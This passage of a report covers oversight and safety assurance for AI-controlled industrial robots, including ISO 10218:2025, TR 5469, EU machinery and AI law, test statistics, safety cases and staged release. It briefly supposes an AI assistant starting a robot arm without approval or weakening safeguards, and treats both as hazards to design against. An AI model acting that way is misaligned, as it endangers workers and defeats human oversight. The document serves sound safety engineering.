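Supervision with a stop button requires no advance approval, but the person must notice the problem and press the button before harm occurs. If that takes 1.5 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres in that time and, with the braking figures used earlier, another 0.25 metres before it stops. By then it has probably hit a worker within reach.

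| How the harm develops | Example | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and reversible | Robots begin to queue in a warehouse | Supervision, with a button to stop or reroute them |
| Fast but reversible | A filling machine puts too much refrigerant in a cylinder | Approval of the batch, a weight limit and a check of each cylinder afterwards |
| Slow at first, then irreversible | A reactor heats up towards a runaway | Approval within narrow limits, an early alarm and an automatic shutdown |
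| Fast and irreversible | An arm restarts with somebody in the cell | Approval of each restart by someone who has looked, plus interlocks that do not depend on the approval |

ASD's ACSC also recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an assistant could treat a homing movement as routine and start the arm without asking. The agency says agents approved for low-risk tasks should not be able to move on to riskier ones by themselves.

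It suggests that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, with a person added when the stakes are high. This advice is less convincing for machinery, because approval from three agents adds little if all three read the same faulty gate switch. A worker who walks over and tries the gate provides better evidence.

The three kinds of oversight can work together on one machine. At the palletiser, a worker looks behind the pallet and approves the restart, which also permits the arm to finish that pallet. The permission ends when the pallet is full, a fault occurs or somebody opens the gate. While the arm is running, anyone nearby can press the emergency stop.

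## Standards, law and the evidence needed to call a system safe

A company that has fitted all of these controls to its palletising cell still has to convince people who did not design it, such as an inspector, an insurer and the workers who clear jams, that the cell is safe. Technical standards describe what engineers generally accept as safe, and laws determine who has to show that a machine is safe and from what date. Together they provide a fairly complete method for showing that a machine with a fixed program is safe, but they leave gaps for learned models that testing alone can't fill.

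### What changed in the industrial robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition, published in February 2025, replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot in use, including its gripper, task and safeguards.

The 2011 edition set one requirement for safety-related controls in general: PL d, with a circuit that still works after any single fault. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the standards committees, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each one a default level. Four of them are:

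| Safety function | Does every application need it? | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Yes | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, triggered by a gate or scanner | Yes | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling device | Under certain conditions | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Yes | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four, probably because it is a backup that somebody has to press, while the protective stop has to work every time somebody opens the gate. A designer may depart from a default level after a more thorough risk assessment, which requires more paperwork.

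Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011, according to Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group and works for Universal Robots. She wrote in Machine Design that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close, and that the 2011 edition will probably lapse in spring 2027. One addition is a *normal stop* for the end of a shift, which must not cause the robot to drop its load. Umbreit expects it to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

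The very weak robots described earlier now form Class I, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test of the greatest force they can exert. Nearly all other robots are in Class II. The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that share a space with people. It covers separation monitoring, force limiting and hand-guided control, in which a person steers the arm directly.

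The revised ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects robot safety, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Its requirements would apply to a flaw that let a stranger raise the arm's speed limit over the network, but not to the theft of a production schedule.

On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts in its Official Journal as harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*). The list, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), also includes a European standard for palletisers and the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, which covers where to place safeguards.

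The legal benefit may last only about 19 weeks. ISO 10218 is listed under the old Machinery Directive, which ends on 20 January 2027 along with the whole list. A standard then needs a new listing under the Directive's successor, the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies to prepare for this in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). Until harmonised standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. ISO 10218 will therefore still be useful evidence without a new listing, but it won't carry the presumption of conformity.

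### Learned behaviour and walking robots

In Part 2, a robot application consists of the gripper or other tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces. This definition suits an arm that repeats one program on one kind of carton. When a policy picks up items of any shape and works out its movements as it goes, engineers have no complete list of workpieces and no finished task program to examine. ANSI's list of the main changes in Part 1 has no entry for learned behaviour.

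A designer can still apply the standard if separate safety functions limit the arm's speed, force and reach, whatever the policy commands. Applying it is much harder if a learned detector triggers the protective stop, because the detector is then part of a safety function that requires PL d by default, and ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI software.

Current standards leave a different gap for humanoid robots. Part 2 can cover an arm on a moving base, but ISO excludes the hazards of the base's movement, so a humanoid's arms could meet the standard even though it doesn't cover the robot's falls. According to the proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the driverless truck standard excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not address industrial sites. Most robot standards are written for robots that are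 fixed in place or stay upright without actively balancing (IEEE, 2025). Cutting the power, the usual response to a fault, is safe only for such robots.

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could fall without power. In June 2026 ISO was still consulting on a committee draft, an early version that can change considerably. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a robot parts supplier that belongs to the working group. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. Part 1 will cover only the robot, and a separate Part 2 will cover putting it to work. The scope excludes public places and robots under continuous human remote control. ISO also has a working draft for industrial mobile robots that balance without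 active control, so a warehouse with trucks, mobile robots and humanoids may eventually need to follow three standards.

### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it

In January 2024 ISO and the IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on using AI in safety-related systems. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its example of a classification scheme starts from what the AI does:

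| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A detector that stops the arm when it sees a person |
| A2 | Part of that system, but can't make its decisions | A model that looks for wear in a safety controller's test data |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts rules for a safety controller |
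| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A model that helps design an operator's warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A gripping policy that changes how often the arm reaches its speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | A sales forecast on an isolated computer |

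The illustrations are not from TR 5469, although it gives a changed demand rate as an example of level C. Most AI controllers in factories probably belong in level C, since their commands affect how often the safeguards have to act.

The scheme then classifies the AI by how far existing methods can verify it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose values they chose or checked themselves can qualify. Class II AI needs additional methods, such as extra testing or a supervising program, to reduce risk enough. Class III covers AI that nobody knows how to verify well enough even with such methods. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the trained network is in Class II or III.

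Class III technology has no accepted route at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, because engineers have to verify only the separation, not the AI. The scheme also restricts learning during operation to level D, so a policy that keeps learning while it moves the arm, and thereby changes how often the safeguards have to act, would not fit. The restriction is there because the more a model changes in use, the less the tests of its earlier behaviour apply.

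TR 5469's successor, TS 22440, should turn some of this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024, and the work continued in several parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, which are to be used with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. Part 3 contains examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as a committee draft in May. An engineer who wants to put a neural network in a safety function therefore has a vocabulary for the problem but no finished requirements to test against.

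### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves. For the few products listed in Part A of Annex I, an independent testing organisation called a *notified body* must take part, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though only the built-in system needs this assessment.

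A learned gripping policy doesn't fall under these entries as long as other parts perform the safety functions, but it probably does if the company uses the policy's own camera model to decide when to stop for people. The Regulation also requires self-evolving control systems with some autonomy to stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

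It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze. The term suggests a model that keeps changing, but a blog post, Cristal Standards (2025), describes a broader reading that includes frozen models because their behaviour came from learning. A blog post is a weak authority on law, but the answer affects most person detectors, which are frozen when a factory installs them. A manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading risks selling a machine without a compulsory assessment, and a recall would cost much more than asking a notified body early.

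The EU's AI Act was going to add a second set of rules, but the European Parliament and Council changed this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the new regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so in principle a manufacturer needs no separate assessment under the AI Act. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to AI in Section B products, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), but each sector's law will include corresponding requirements. The Commission has to add those for machinery to the Machinery Regulation.

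| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to products in Section A, and the Machinery Regulation's new AI requirements should apply by then |

The AI Act dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They leave about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems apply, but its additional AI requirements may not.

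The December 2027 date can also matter to industry, because the Act's stand-alone category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's help desk for the Act says that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and it lists detecting a need for maintenance among its examples. This definition is broader than the engineering one, so a model that predicts pump failures in a gas network could be a safety component under the Act even if machine engineers would not call it one.

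### American workplace law

The United States has no federal workplace rule specific to robots. OSHA applies general rules, such as those on machine guarding and lockout. It also applies a clause in its founding law that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. For robot hazards, OSHA's *Hazard Recognition* refers readers to a 2021 chapter of the agency's technical manual and a 1984 government publication. ANSI R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary.

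European manufacturers have to show that a machine is safe before they sell it, while American law mostly regulates the employer who uses it. An American factory could install a learned person detector as a safeguard without any outside body examining it first. If it failed, an inspector could cite the employer under the general rules, using the voluntary standard as evidence of which hazards the industry recognised. The American approach adapts to new technology without new legislation, but much of the scrutiny comes after somebody gets hurt, as it did at Ajin.

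### Why nobody can simply test for long enough

Neither system of law gives a number of hours after which a learned controller counts as safe. The calculation is simple if dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is:

e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the test has to be long enough that a machine at the limit would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives:

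T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The PL d band allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, T is about 3 million hours, which would take one machine running day and night 342 years.

| Limit to show | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
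| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

A single dangerous failure doesn't disprove a claimed rate of one per million hours, but it lengthens the test. Reaching the same confidence then takes about 4.7 million hours, or roughly 540 years on one machine.

Engineers avoid having to test a relay for 342 years by using failure records from large numbers of similar parts, whose wear they understand. A learned model has no such record, and its errors depend on its inputs. Many of its operating hours also provide no relevant evidence. If a person detector monitors an empty cell all night, those hours don't test whether it can detect people.

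For a detector, it makes more sense to count the times people enter the robot's area than to count hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, the detector must find every person in 2,995 independent entries. If the claim is about people who kneel, and only 1 in 100 people who enter kneels, collecting that many cases takes about 300,000 ordinary entries. It is much quicker to ask volunteers to kneel behind a pallet next to a robot with its power locked off, but the test is valid only if they crouch and dress as real workers do.

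### Fleets, simulation and deliberate faults

A fleet shortens the calendar time, but only if its machines are alike. The formula gives just ten hours for a fleet of 300,000 warehouse robots. That result is not acceptable, because ten hours of one night would not include winter coats, afternoon glare or the holiday rush. The robots would also share one software version, so a flaw that appears only in December would affect all of them at once. A fleet's hours count fully only if the sites and conditions represent those where the machine will work.

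Hours without a reported failure are evidence of safety only if somebody notices each failure. Most dangerous commands harm nobody because nobody is in the way, so they can go unnoticed. If staff recognise only half of them, 3 million hours without a report support an upper limit of two dangerous commands per million hours instead of one. A company can improve this evidence by recording every time a safeguard has to intervene.

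Simulation can produce rare situations as often as engineers like. They can estimate how often each dangerous situation occurs on the site, simulate it many times and add up the results:

λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

Here f is how often a situation occurs per hour, and p is the probability that the system fails dangerously in it. Suppose that once per 1,000 hours the system restarts while somebody is hidden behind the pallet. If 30,000 simulated cases produce no dangerous failures, p is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and this situation adds less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

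That takes far less time than a real-time test, but it assumes that the simulated camera images and people resemble real ones and that the estimate of f is right. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of, however many cases the computer runs. Fraunhofer IKS used 10,000 simulated scenarios to compare protective measures around a learned robot controller. Simulation suits this kind of comparison because an error in the simulator may affect all the versions in a similar way. A claim about how safe one version is, rather than which is safer, needs more evidence. Even with a perfect simulator, if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the result would still have been consistent with one unsafe scenario in about 3,300.

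*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose, such as unplugging a sensor, freezing a program or delaying a message, to see whether the machine reaches its safe state. Huang and colleagues used it to find that their prototype took two seconds to respond to a failed sensor, a delay that normal running might not have revealed for years. If a system handles 299 randomly chosen faults correctly, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it handles at least 99% of such faults. The claim covers only the kinds of fault they sampled. For an AI system, these should include wrong information as well as broken parts, such as a false "cell empty" message sent while every component is working.

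### What a simple independent safeguard changes

The target of one dangerous event per million hours becomes realistic if the AI shares it with a separate safety function. In the earlier example, the AI controller issues a dangerous command once per 1,000 hours and the safety function fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Engineers can show the first figure with about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days on one machine. They can show the second with 2,995 successful trials, which could be run in a few days, or derive it from the failure records of the safety function's parts. Multiplying the two limits gives one dangerous event per million hours. Confidence in this combined figure is closer to 90% than 95%, since either test could have passed by luck.

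So if the failures are independent, 125 days and some staged trials can replace 342 years of testing. Independence is very hard to test. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the AI's errors also defeat the safeguard, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 errors, none of which defeat it. At one error per 1,000 hours, this would again take 3 million hours. Engineers can speed up the test by provoking errors, but the argument for independence has to rest mainly on the design features described earlier, such as separate sensors.

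The safeguard's simplicity matters for the same reason. Engineers can list everything that can go wrong with a gate switch and two contactors, and test most of it. If the safeguard were a second neural network, it would need its own long test.

### The safety case

Test results, wiring diagrams and failure records need an argument that connects them to a conclusion about safety. A *safety case*, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. TR 5469 suggests such an argument for AI, with acceptance criteria for collecting the data, learning from it and producing the output. For a person detector, these criteria might cover the number of images of kneeling people, how engineers chose the model's threshold, and the longest delay before a stop signal.

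The main claim for the palletising cell could be that a request from the AI assistant starts the arm with somebody inside less than once per million hours. Some of the supporting claims would be:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command that can power the motors depends on the safety relay | Wiring diagrams, and a test of each command, including homing and test cycles | A maintenance port that bypasses the relay |
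| The relay blocks a start until a person resets it | Failure rates of the parts, and fault injection | A way for software to send the reset signal |
| Whoever presses reset has looked behind the pallet | Position of the buttons, and unannounced observation of restarts | Workers who press both buttons without looking |
| The assistant can't weaken the safeguards | Separate sensors and access rights, and a barrier that keeps the scanner's view clear | A new stacking pattern that hides part of the floor |

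The third claim is the weakest because its evidence concerns habits, which change. A reader could miss that weakness in a stack of test reports, but can see from the argument exactly what depends on the third claim. The company can then add personal keys, so that the main claim no longer depends on everyone remembering to look.

A safety case can also give false assurance. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Someone who gains nothing from the system being judged safe should therefore try to refute each claim, and could start with the last column of the table.

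### Releasing an AI system in stages

Some evidence exists only after the system meets the real site. Staged release limits the harm it can do while engineers collect that evidence.

In the **advice only** stage, the AI suggests a setpoint or a restart, and a person checks the machine and acts. Engineers record each disagreement and find out whether the AI or the person was right. Agreement is weaker evidence because people tend to accept automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias. Evonik's operators at Marl work this way.

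**Parallel running without control** avoids that bias. The AI receives live data and writes its commands to a log that the operators don't see, while the plant runs as before. Engineers then compare the log with what people did and found. The earlier example of a site with 50 cells and 1,000 restarts a day assumed that one restart in 1,000 would be dangerous, or about one a day. To show that it recognises at least 99% of dangerous restarts, the assistant has to get 299 in a row right, which takes about ten months. Somebody also has to look into each cell and independently record what is there.

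Parallel running can't show how the AI's own actions change the site, because those actions aren't carried out. For example, it won't reveal that a palletising policy's bad stack would block the scanner's view, or that a reactor responds to the AI's setpoints more slowly than the model predicts.

**Limited control** tests this within narrow bounds, for example a 3% change in steam flow, or one cell at 250 mm per second with engineers present. The bounds need independent enforcement, and the company should decide beforehand what ends the trial. A dangerous command that the safety relay blocked should count as a failure of the AI, even though nobody was in danger, because otherwise a good safeguard would make a bad controller look safe. Having an engineer ready to take over doesn't always help. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes control from a cautious automated car because they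 don't know there is black ice on the road.

Testing a system in a working factory before it has passed its assessment can also raise a legal question. The Omnibus lets EU countries permit real-world tests of AI in Section B products, which now include machinery, but a country must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

### Which changes require new tests

Test results apply to the system that engineers tested, in the place where they tested it. *Change control* is the procedure for deciding which tests to repeat when the system or the place changes.

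| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model, including a supplier's update | It may make errors in different situations | All recorded test cases, the calibration of any failure monitor, and parallel running |
| New prompt, software tool or set of manuals | The same model may propose different commands | All recorded test cases, and attempts to reach the motors by other commands; parallel running if it can now do more |
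| New, moved or reprogrammed camera | Its images differ from those in the tests | Detection by posture, cover and light; response time; floor coverage |
| Heavier boxes, new gripper or higher speed | The arm takes longer to stop or presses harder | Stopping time, safety distances and contact forces |
| Moved pallet, fence or shelf | It creates blind spots or shortens distances | Scanner coverage, the view from the reset button, and safety distances |
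| New program or limits in the safety controls | Every argument about the AI relies on them | The affected safety functions, from sensor to brakes, and the fault injection |

Prompt edits are the easiest changes to overlook because anyone with access can make one in a minute. Engineers can trace which outputs depend on a changed line in an ordinary PLC program, but they have no comparable way to prove that a new sentence in a prompt affects only the intended answers. Automatically running several hundred recorded cases after every edit takes little effort and catches many problems. A supplier that hosts the model can also change it without telling the factory, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of updates.

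Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A physical or digital change can qualify if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protective measures. A factory that plans to connect an AI agent to an old robot cell should therefore check first whether the change would give it the manufacturer's legal obligations.

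Frequent retraining limits what operating experience can show about safety. If 1,000 identical machines run day and night and receive a new policy every 30 days, each version collects at most 720,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours support an upper limit on the dangerous failure rate of only about one per 240,000 hours, and the count restarts with the next version. Tests of an independent safety relay remain valid through these updates, provided the new policy doesn't trigger the relay more often than its design allows.
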